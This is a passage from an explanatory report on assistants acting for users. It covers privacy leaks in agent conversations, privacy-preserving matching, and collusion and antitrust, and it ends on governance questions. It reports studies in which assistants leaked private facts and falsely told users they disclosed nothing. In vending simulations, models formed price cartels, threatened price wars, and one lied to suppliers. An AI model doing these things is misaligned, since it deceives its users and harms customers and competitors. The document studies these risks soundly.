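Long conversations can have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues set up 4,410 pairings in which an assistant with a detailed memory of its user's life contacted someone such as a landlord or psychiatrist, played by another AI. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One small reasoning model leaked about three times as much in six turns of conversation as in one turn, while a Llama model leaked little in either case. Models that shared more of the information a task required also shared more unnecessary information. Telling the models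 to protect private information reduced the leaks overall but didn't stop them. GPT-5 decided which disclosures were inappropriate, so the results partly depend on its judgment.

In a negotiation, the most damaging fact to reveal is often the user's limit, meaning the worst terms they would accept. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models on errands such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. They revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. To measure the harm, Liu also wrote a simple rule-based negotiator, which won 70 percent of the gain available to its user. When Liu added one sentence stating the user's limit, it won nothing, because the scripted opponent then offered exactly the limit and refused to move. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so the usual loss is probably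 smaller for now.

An assistant can also reveal facts about its user without stating them. For example, opening only the apartment listings with step-free access suggests something about the user's health. *AgentTell* (2026) studied such leaks by assistants that browse websites. In 34.5 percent of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the assistant told its user that it had disclosed nothing personal, so users can't rely on assistants to report their own leaks.

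The memory an assistant keeps for convenience adds to the risk. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) had Gemini send emails to other people, in a small demonstration that didn't involve other assistants. Gemini disclosed 71 percent of the remembered facts at least once, though the conversations that led to the emails hadn't mentioned them. They included a home address, an immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage.

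Revealing little can also hurt users. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five assistants private calendars and had them arrange five meetings in sequence, each involving three of the assistants. Assistants often had to move their users' errands to make room, and some errands were more disruptive to move than others. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its users' calendars, but of the seven models tested, it caused its users the most unnecessary disruption and divided the burden least evenly. Zou and colleagues explain that silence can deprive other assistants of the information they need to share burdens fairly. However, Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and caused the least unnecessary disruption. Both models scheduled only about 77 percent of their meetings, and the disruption figures leave out the meetings they failed to schedule.

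The study also describes older scheduling programs that exchange fixed messages. One tells whoever is calling the meeting how inconvenient every slot would be, which finds a convenient time but exposes the whole calendar. Another exchanges only proposals and replies about particular times. Neither can add a remark about why a user is busy, which is an advantage over free conversation.

### Hiding one request in a count

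Noise can protect the numbers in a shared feed. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data makes little difference to the probability of any published result. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, give the definition, which dates from 2006:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomized procedure that produces the result, D is everyone's data, D′ is the same data with one person's entry changed, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often zero.

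Suppose the clinic publishes the number of requests for 9:00. Ana and Chloe, who both asked for that slot, want to know whether Ben did. The true count is 3 if he did and 2 if he didn't. Before publishing the count, the clinic adds a random whole number to it: 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving each time. The clinic then publishes 3 with probability 1/3 if Ben asked for 9:00 and 1/6 if he didn't. No published number is more than twice as likely in one case as in the other, so the guarantee holds with e^ε = 2 and δ = 0. If Ana initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that Ben had asked for 9:00, the published number can't raise her estimate above 67 percent.

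The clinic can't simply repeat this every minute with fresh noise, because Ana could average the results, and ten updates could make one case 1,024 times as likely as the other. Hsu and colleagues instead keep running totals with special counters whose error grows slowly with the number of updates.

### Why a useful assignment can't be private

A slightly wrong count can still be useful, but each person's assignment has to depend on that person's data.

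Hsu and colleagues show this with a case that involves no competition. In a medical version, 100 patients each need either a heart clinic or a fertility clinic, and each clinic has 100 free slots. If an assignment sends 90 patients to the right clinic, anyone who reads it can guess a patient's need correctly 90 percent of the time. With the privacy level used for the count, a patient who needs either clinic can be at most twice as likely to be sent there as one who doesn't. Even the best procedure then sends only two-thirds of the patients to the right clinic, compared with half for coin tosses.

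Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced a weaker condition, joint differential privacy. It leaves a person's own result out of the comparison:

Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ differ only in person i's data, and the subscript −i means everyone's results except i's. The heart patient's own appointment may reveal her condition, but the other 99 patients can learn almost nothing about it, even if they compare all their appointments. The two clinics can send everyone to the right place under this guarantee, because with so many free slots no patient's result has to depend on another's.

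Kearns and colleagues wanted this condition partly to make people willing to take part. They imagine a service that sends everyone to whichever destination the minority prefers, the beach or the mountains. If mountain lovers have a bare majority, each has reason not to register, since one fewer could switch the destination from the beach to the mountains. This reason almost disappears if no single report can noticeably affect what the service tells other people.

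Hsu and colleagues achieve joint privacy for scarce goods by using prices that nobody pays. Assistants take part in a simulated auction much like the one that gave the clinic its prices of 15, 5 and 0. The system publishes only prices based on noisy counts of the bids, and each assistant works out its user's slot from those prices and the user's own values. The method needs many identical slots of each type. The guarantee requires roughly eight times as many to halve the permitted loss in total value.

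Hsu and colleagues prove that every method needs several copies of each item to hide users' choices. The clinic has only one slot at each of its three times, so Ben's appointment is always the one that Ana and Chloe didn't get. With 50 slots at each time and a few left over, a little noise could hide his choice.

Even then, two leaks remain. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that these methods assume everyone's values are known in advance, so they don't protect Ben while his assistant is still learning his. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) mentions leaks through visible competition for shared resources. For example, if Ben says he is about to book and the last 9:00 slot disappears a minute later, Ana can guess that he took it.

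### Computing with bids that nobody can read

Noise limits what results reveal, but someone still has to collect the true data. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by letting several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read alone.

The first large practical use of secure multiparty computation was an auction for Danish sugar-beet farmers on 14 January 2008 (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*). The farmers grew beets under contract for Danisco, the country's only processor. When the European Union cut its subsidies, contracts needed to move to the farmers who could use them most profitably. Bids reveal a farmer's finances and productivity, which Danisco could have used against the farmers when it renegotiated their contracts. But the farmers couldn't run the auction without Danisco, because it administered the contracts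 and held some of them as security for debts.

The solution was to split each bid among three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers. This method is called secret sharing. In the clinic example, if Ben's assistant is submitting the number 31, it picks a random slope, say 5, and sends the servers the values of 31 + 5x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 36, 41 and 46. Any two servers could combine their values to work out the line and its value at x = 0, which is 31. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one server's value reveals nothing about the number submitted.

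The servers can add numbers without reconstructing them. If Ana's assistant submits 10 with a slope of 3, its shares are 13, 16 and 19. Each server adds its two shares, which gives 49, 57 and 65. Those lie on a line that starts at 41, the sum of 31 and 10.

In the auction, 1,229 farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices. The servers added up the hidden amounts and searched for the price at which supply met demand. They started in the middle of the price range and compared total supply with total demand to determine which half to search next. About 12 comparisons were enough to find the price. The farmers traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

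Bogetoft and colleagues timed only test runs with random bids. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, reports that the real auction's computation took about 30 minutes, mostly to decrypt the shares. That is fast enough for an overnight match, though a match might need many more comparisons than the auction did.

The protection depends on keeping the servers separate. Anyone who combined the data from two of the three could have read every bid. An Estonian industry association used the same approach in 2011 to compare its members' finances. Talviste reports that three companies hosted the servers, but one person administered them all and could have recombined the data. The association used the system twice and then switched to a more open method.

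People can also infer hidden bids from the result. If a mediator sets the price halfway between Ben's limit of 31 and Ana's limit of 10, Ben can work out Ana's limit from his own and the price of 20.5. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a similar system.

### What the protection costs

Noise affects small groups the most. The noise in the clinic example changes the count by 1⅓ requests on average, whatever the true number is. That hardly matters to a hospital with 300 requests, but a rural clinic with three would be planning from a number that is wrong two times out of three. A large hospital would have the same problem counting the few patients who need a sign-language interpreter, so it would need another way to find out how many interpreters to book.

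Encryption makes mistakes harder to find. Checking that a clearinghouse followed its published rule requires access to the submitted lists, which nobody has under secure computation. The servers could run the check as another hidden computation, but it would still miss errors nobody thought to test for, such as assistants wrongly assuming that everyone prefers mornings. The Danish system also had no protection against cheating bidders. Its designers thought the risk was small, partly because a farmer would have had to take the bidding software apart to cheat, which an AI assistant might find much easier.

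Appeals also become harder. If Ben gets 15:00 and objects, the clinic can't show him that a more urgent patient got 9:00, because it has never seen the other patients' data. If the procedure adds noise, he may also have lost the slot partly by chance. Bogetoft and colleagues present not seeing the data as an advantage, since no party has to take sole responsibility for storing sensitive information, but it can also mean that nobody can explain a decision to the person contesting it. One remedy would be to let two of the three servers open a disputed record for an independent reviewer, under conditions that users know before they join.

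### Ranking the arrangements

The table ranks the arrangements from 1, which reveals the least, to 4, which reveals the most. It leaves out that, in every arrangement, the clinic sees who arrives at 9:00 and the company behind an assistant may know everything the assistant knows.

| | Without remedies | With remedies | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 1 | 1 | Rough counts |
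| Prices | 2 | 3 | Who paid how much for which slot |
| Clearinghouse | 3 | 2 | Clues from the assignment |
| Negotiation | 4 | 4 | What assistants say, and the agreed price |

Privacy remedies help the clearinghouse most. Secure computation can hide the rankings it would otherwise store, while a payment company still has to know whom to charge. But if priority depends on urgency, somebody has to check users' claims of urgency, which may require seeing medical evidence.

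Negotiation ranks last for privacy because an assistant gives information directly to a party with an interest in using it. A neutral mediator would prevent most accidental disclosures, but the assistants would then no longer negotiate directly with each other.

A plain feed reveals the least, but it leaves the clinic's average total at 103 points. Reaching 130 requires knowing how much the early slot matters to Ben, but not why. Noise is of little use with only three slots, so the best protection is probably a form that records how many points each patient would lose by moving and has no space for an explanation.

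## When coordination becomes collusion

Assistants that can tell the clinic how much their users would lose by moving can also tell each other. Under the clinic's prices, Ben paid 15 points for 9:00 and Ana paid 5 for noon. If the three assistants first agree that Ben's will request only 9:00, Ana's only noon and Chloe's only 15:00, there is no congestion and every price stays at zero. The assignment is still the best one, worth 130 points, but Ben and Ana now pay the clinic nothing. This agreement is bid rigging, which American prosecutors can treat as a crime when competing companies do it.

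Sellers can do the same. Two plumbers' assistants might divide a town between them so that neither plumber has to drive across it. Customers would wait less for a visit, but each would get only one quote. A group of assistants could also use the same kind of messages to agree to boycott a supplier or ignore requests from outsiders.

Rivals collude when they limit competition among themselves and gain at other people's expense. In an explicit agreement, they tell each other what they will do. In tacit collusion, they never discuss their plans, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals coordinate through a common intermediary (the hub), such as a supplier or a software company. The hub's dealings with each rival are the spokes, and lawyers call an understanding among the rivals themselves the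 rim.

### Pricing by language models

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learn to set prices by trial and error can collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without communicating. But the programs needed a very large number of practice rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors among the practical barriers to using such programs. Language models avoid the long training and take instructions in ordinary sentences.

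In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for its later rounds. The instructions asked for the highest long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. In the experiment's demand model, if a unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is about $1.92. Each seller earns about 50% more at the higher price than at the competitive one.

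The researchers compared two prompts that a shop owner could read without noticing anything wrong, and the agents settled above the competitive price with both. One prompt reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower with it. With the other, profits came close to the joint maximum, and the agents' notes showed more concern about starting a price war.

Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. In a study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software.

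Whether a high price lasts depends on how much the sellers care about the future. Suppose n sellers share a daily profit of 1. A seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole 1 today and earns nothing afterward, because the others start a price war. If a seller values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, keeping to the high price is worth

(1/n) · 1/(1 − δ),

which is at least 1 only if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two sellers therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. The least patient seller decides the matter, since one cheat is enough to end the arrangement.

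Results from identical agents may not carry over to real markets, where firms use different models, prompts and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines such differences and, as its title indicates, describes the collusion as fragile. Its agents see their own prices, sales and profits but not the demand function, which is closer to what a real shop knows.

### Price floors on a simulated street

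Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, published a simulation in July 2026. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines side by side for a simulated year and could email each other. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus.

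Sol's price cut made sense. If three machines split sales equally at $2.15, each earns about 22 cents for every drink sold on the street. A machine that takes all the sales at $2.14 earns 64 cents. The extra 42 cents equals about two days of profit under the truce, so in a serious price war Sol would soon have lost more than it gained. But Opus only matched the cut, so everyone's margin barely changed.

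Andon Labs' later report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), confirms that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also offered rivals cheap stock if they kept to the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products.

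Some press accounts overstate how profitable collusion was in the simulation. Dagens attributes Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 to collusion, but that was its average score when it ran a machine alone, with no rivals to collude with.

Collusion hasn't steadily increased or decreased with newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other without colluding. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, though it lied to suppliers about what it had been paying.

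That is a large change from Opus 5, and it suggests that developers can train a model not to fix prices. But there were few games, the rivals differed, and the models in the July simulation recognized that it was a simulation. A model that refuses an emailed invitation to join a cartel might still collude tacitly, because tacit collusion requires no invitation.

A written ban may not be enough to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested simulated firms run by language models, which chose how much of each product to sell. Without any rule against collusion, half of 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs when software outside the firms' control enforced published rules with automatic penalties. A real regulator doesn't see every move, as the enforcer in a simulation does.

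The paper also cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping assistants. If assistants tend to pick the first item on a list, the platform can put expensive items there and the sellers can raise their prices, without any agreement between them. Better assistants would help with this more than antitrust law.

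### The RealPage case

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords each day. Landlords don't have to follow the recommendations, but Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the software's use of confidential data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and later added several large landlords to the case. It alleged that competing landlords fed their private data into the same software, which aligned their rents.

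Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Similar prices don't prove a conspiracy, and a landlord may read rivals' advertisements and match their rents. Tacit collusion is therefore usually legal in the United States, even when tenants pay as much as they would under a cartel.

Hub-and-spoke cases depend on the "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to insist on minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and went along with it. A company would be doing something similar if it offered rival garages a pricing assistant and told them it works best if everyone follows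 its advice.

By contrast, in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by customers against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software from Cendyn. On appeal, the customers no longer argued that the hotels had conspired with each other, and they didn't allege that the software shared confidential data between hotels. Buying the same advice separately wasn't enough to support the claim. In another case about Cendyn, a judge quoted by Greenberg Traurig (2026) mentions an executive's alleged warning to hotels against a "race to the bottom". Messages like that could help to prove an agreement among the hotels themselves, known as a rim.

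The settlement proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage keep selling recommendations but restrict what goes into them. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a ban on using competitively sensitive information to set rents. RealPage could train its software on private data only if the data is at least a year old, according to Fortune. ProPublica reports that the company would also have to stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive information and remove or redesign features that align competitors' prices or restrict rent decreases. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance.

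Several landlords have settled too. A judge approved the deal with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). In June the judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In July the government filed a proposed judgment against a third landlord, Willow Bridge.

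These settlements don't establish when using the same software amounts to an agreement. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge ends the claim without a trial or a ruling on any question of fact or law. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that landlords can carry on mostly as before. That seems too relaxed, because landlords that pool current private data would be doing what the government has sued over. But the settlements leave a landlord free to follow software that uses only public data.

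Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation. In the *Eturas* case, a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap online discounts at 3 percent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part, unless they objected, reported it or kept giving larger discounts. A seller whose assistant receives such a message may therefore need to do more than ignore it, which is possible only if the seller knows the message arrived.

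### A million assistants that refuse a price

An assistant company could tell a seller that none of its million users will pay more than $30 for a service. Supporters would call this a consumer cooperative that gives individuals the bargaining power large companies already have, while critics would call it a buyers' cartel that pushes prices below what sellers would get in a competitive market.

Either can be right, depending on the seller. Suppose a garage has no competitors, each service costs it $20 to provide, and 100 customers value the service at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. The garage earns most by charging $60 and serving 40 customers. If all the assistants refuse to pay more than $30, it still makes $10 on each service and serves 70 customers. Its profit falls from $1,600 to $700, but the customers' gain rises from $800 to $2,450, so the combined total rises from $2,400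 to $3,150.

Suppose there are 100 independent cleaners, whose lowest acceptable fees are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and 100 customers who each value a visit at $60. With competition, the fee is $60 and 60 cleaners get work. Together they earn $1,800 more than the least they would have accepted. If the customers' assistants refuse to pay more than $30, only 30 cleaners work. The customers gain $900, the cleaners lose $1,350, and 30 cleaners who would have worked for less than $60 get no work.

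American antitrust law has no general exemption for consumers. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners who had agreed on what to pay farmers for beets, and held that the law protects sellers as well as buyers. But in 1985 it treated a buying cooperative of office-supply shops more leniently, because joint buying can save money. Courts weigh the effects of such a cooperative unless it has market power or controls something its rivals need. Political boycotts by consumers have constitutional protection, but a boycott meant only to get a lower price is harder to defend. A joint refusal by a million assistants would be a new kind of case.

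EU competition rules bind "undertakings", meaning bodies engaged in economic activity. A person who buys for private use isn't one, so a group of consumers can agree on the most they will pay without breaking Article 101. But the companies that run their assistants are undertakings. If Meta and OpenAI agreed on a price that their assistants would refuse, that would be an agreement between undertakings. If one company set such a price alone for its own users, and it was dominant, the more likely problem would be abuse of a dominant position.

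The European Commission's 2023 guidelines distinguish open joint negotiation by business buyers from secret coordination by companies that still buy separately. Joint purchasing is unlikely to raise concerns if the members together have at most 15 percent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. An assistant company could voluntarily adopt a similar limit. It could also negotiate openly, let users leave at any time, and accept any price its user wants to pay. The last condition weakens the group's refusal, because a customer who values the garage's service at $100 would rather pay $60 than go without. But if the assistant refused a price that customer wanted to pay, it would be serving the group at the customer's expense.

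### Opportunities and safeguards in each arrangement

A clearinghouse already connects competitors, so its rules determine whether they also have an agreement with one another. In 2002, young doctors sued the organizations behind the residency match, claiming that it helped hospitals hold down pay. Congress protected the match in a 2004 law, which ended that claim without a trial on whether the match had lowered pay. The law didn't protect hospitals that agreed with one another on pay. A clearinghouse for assistants could reduce similar suspicions of collusion by leaving prices out of the match, admitting anyone who meets published conditions, and keeping each seller's data from the others.

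Investigators have to tell whether a high congestion charge reflects scarcity or collusion, since both raise prices at busy times. A formula that ties the charge to measured demand would help, because outsiders could check the charge against the number of free slots. Returning the revenue to users would also remove the operator's reason to inflate the charge.

A price feed can make tacit collusion easier by showing rivals every price cut. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete firms actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose 15 to 20 percent within a year. Svend Albæk and colleagues, who studied the episode, think publication helped the firms coordinate because they could no longer hide discounts from each other.

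The one-year delay for RealPage's private data addresses this problem, but Ana needs to know a clinic's current openings. A feed should therefore publish free capacity immediately and delay or omit private transaction prices. Even live capacity data could help sellers collude, because it shows which rivals have many empty slots and are therefore most likely to cut their prices. Capacity data helped customers in the freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, but the simulation couldn't test this risk because its carriers changed their prices by a fixed formula and couldn't respond strategically.

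Explicit agreements to collude are easiest to make when assistants negotiate directly, but the messages leave a record. The simplest safeguard is to let assistants negotiate only with the other side of the market, with exceptions for approved exchanges such as swapping appointments. Companies could also keep logs that an investigator can open with legal authority. Those logs would include private facts that assistants accidentally reveal, so access to them needs strict limits.

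| | Easiest form of collusion | How easy to detect | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Hub-and-spoke | Fairly easy if auditors can see the rules and lists | Open entry, no exchange of sellers' data |
| Prices | Tacit collusion, bid rigging | Hard, because scarcity also moves prices | Published formula, revenue returned to users |
| Shared data | Tacit collusion | Hard, because sellers need not send messages | Live capacity, delayed or no private prices |
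| Negotiation | Explicit agreement | Easy with logs, hard without | Limits on talks between rivals, protected logs |

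## Who may set the rules

Somebody has to set every rule in these schemes, including a ban on talks between rival sellers' assistants. A computer can sort patients by urgency, but it can't decide whether urgency should count for more than waiting time. Somebody also has to choose how much currency each person gets, which figures a feed publishes, and whether an assistant may bluff. Each choice leaves some people worse off than another would, and they can fairly ask who had the right to make it.

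### What makes a rule legitimate

A rule is legitimate if who made it and how they made it give the people it binds good reason to accept it, even when it goes against them. A good rule is not necessarily legitimate. If a passer-by walked into the clinic and reassigned the three slots by urgency, the total would rise to 130 points, but Ana would be right to ignore him.

A rule can be legitimate because people consented to it or elected the officials who made it. It can also be legitimate because the procedure is fair, as when a clinic draws lots in public, or because people do better by following the rule than by ignoring it. Legitimacy can also come from people's ability to contest a decision or leave, which gives whoever runs the scheme a reason to treat them well.

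These sources can conflict. Drawing lots at the clinic is fair, but it yields only 103 points on average. The outcome of a vote depends on when it is held. Once Ana is first in the queue, she and Chloe vote down the best assignment. The evening before, when Ana still expects to gain from it, she and Ben vote it through. Even if it passes, the clinic still has to compensate Chloe.

### Companies that build assistants

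Until there is a law, the companies that design assistants are writing the rules, as Clubic points out. Anthropic's planned negotiating norms are one example. The best argument for letting them do so is that a developer can change how millions of assistants behave with one update and sees early what goes wrong. Its users also have some choice, since anyone who dislikes how Muse bargains can try a dot or Gemini.

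However, that choice gives a developer only its own users' consent. If it lets its assistants bluff, it does so without the consent of the garage owner they negotiate with or the patients who still phone the clinic. Even its own users probably chose the assistant for its price or abilities, and they may lose everything it has learned about them if they leave. Developers therefore have a good claim to set rules for their own assistants' conduct, such as honesty or asking before a purchase, but a much weaker claim to decide who gets the 9:00 slot.

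### Marketplaces and the Amazon dispute

The owner of a marketplace suffers much of the harm from crowding and fraud there, and it can enforce its rules. When Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalized parts of the store. Meta, which had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse, says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it.

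The main objection is that Amazon has a stake in the answer. It launched its own AI shopping products in 2025, and it sells advertising to companies that want shoppers' attention. Perplexity, an AI company Amazon has sued, argued that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in Amazon's store, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

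That lawsuit is the main American test of whether a marketplace can keep a user's assistant out. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to stay out, both before and after Comet's release. It also wanted the assistant to send an identifying label, which would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal law against computer hacking and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from the store while the case went on.

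On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose shoppers to criminal charges for helping the assistant get in. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading. But the court limited its decision to the hacking laws and the facts before it, and in a footnote it left Amazon free to regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

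Amazon has since relied on that freedom. On 10 September the appeals court turned down Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, with a notice that an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed." At about the same time it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin notes that the block and the complaint are both based on contract law.

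The amended case is still open. At a November hearing, the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge narrowed the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

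The appeals court's reasoning helps users less than it may seem to, because if an assistant's visit counts as the user's own, the terms that bind the user also limit the assistant. Most people accept such terms without reading them, so their consent is weak. That may be tolerable at a shop, because a shopper who wants to use Muse can buy a kettle elsewhere. The same terms would be much harder to defend at the only clinic in town.

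### Standards bodies

A standards body can require rival companies to agree before anything changes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's more than 150 partners, which include direct competitors, would not stay together if one of them controlled the standard. A2A joined MCP at the foundation in August 2026, but power is distributed very differently in the two protocols.

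The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project gives its governance seats to individuals and reserves none for companies, to prevent capture by a single organization. Core maintainers vote on proposals, but lead maintainers can veto their decisions and serve for life, according to the project's description of the roles. In April 2026 the project added a second lead maintainer, and an engineer from Amazon Web Services joined the core group (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A proposal on how to amend the governance rules allows five days for comments and rejects 30 as excessive. The project says five days leave time for at least one meeting of the core maintainers, but they meet every two weeks, so the comment period could pass without one.

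Companies hold the seats on the Agent2Agent (A2A) steering committee. In March 2026 it had one member each from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Under A2A's governance rules, a meeting needs at least four of the eight members, and a majority of those present can usually decide, so three companies may be enough to make a decision. The rules also call for a new way of choosing members 18 months after the project began, unless the committee picks another date. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) gives the start date as 23 June 2025, so the change is due in late December 2026.

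The Agentic AI Foundation had more than 250 members by August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), but most have little power over it. The foundation reserves eight board seats for members who pay $350,000, and all eight memberships are taken. Members who pay $200,000 together elect one representative. Nonprofits, universities and government agencies can join for free but can't vote. According to TechIntelPro, these members include Consumer Reports, which tests products for American consumers. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists an Amazon Web Services director as chair and a Google manager as treasurer, with other seats for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

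These fees don't buy control of MCP's text. MCP Directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* explains that the board handles strategic investment, while the maintainers kept their own hierarchy. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, reports that anyone may attend the technical committee's meetings and that members at every level may join its working groups, including one on commerce. Votes are less evenly split at the Universal Commerce Protocol, where Google and Shopify had eight of the 12 on the technical council as of April 2026, according to UCP's governance rules.

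The main weakness of these bodies is that most of the companies with votes build assistants or sell the computing that assistants run on, while clinics and patients have no seats of their own. This matters because a small technical choice can decide who gets into a market. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began with a missing label. If MCP required such a label instead of only advising it, a marketplace could recognize abusive software more easily, but could also shut out every assistant that competes with its own. Amazon and the companies that build assistants have opposite interests in that decision, and both have seats at the foundation.

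### States

Governments have the strongest claim to democratic authorization. They can also bind people who refuse to join and give users a right to appeal.

So far the United States has mostly left the content of agent standards to industry. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and the initiative doesn't address which patient should come first. In the Perplexity case, Judge Smith added that his court was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents.

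The European Union has more laws that affect assistants, though it wrote most of them with other products in mind. The Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms such as Amazon's marketplace. A gatekeeper may not unfairly rank its own products above rivals'. It must also give users, or a third party they authorize, continuous access to the data they generate there. A shopper in Lisbon could therefore authorize an assistant to fetch her order history from Amazon, but the act doesn't clearly give her the right to have the assistant shop there. The act also covers virtual assistants, so a dominant assistant could itself become a gatekeeper service, although the first designations, in 2023, included none.

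Under the EU's AI Act, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The act also treats software that screens job applicants or triages emergency patients as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight once those rules take effect. An ordinary booking system is probably not high-risk. Data protection law lets Europeans contest, with some exceptions, fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, which could include job assignments made by a matching system. Clubic reports that France's competition authority called in July for open standards for commerce between AI agents, so that no dominant company could dictate the rules.

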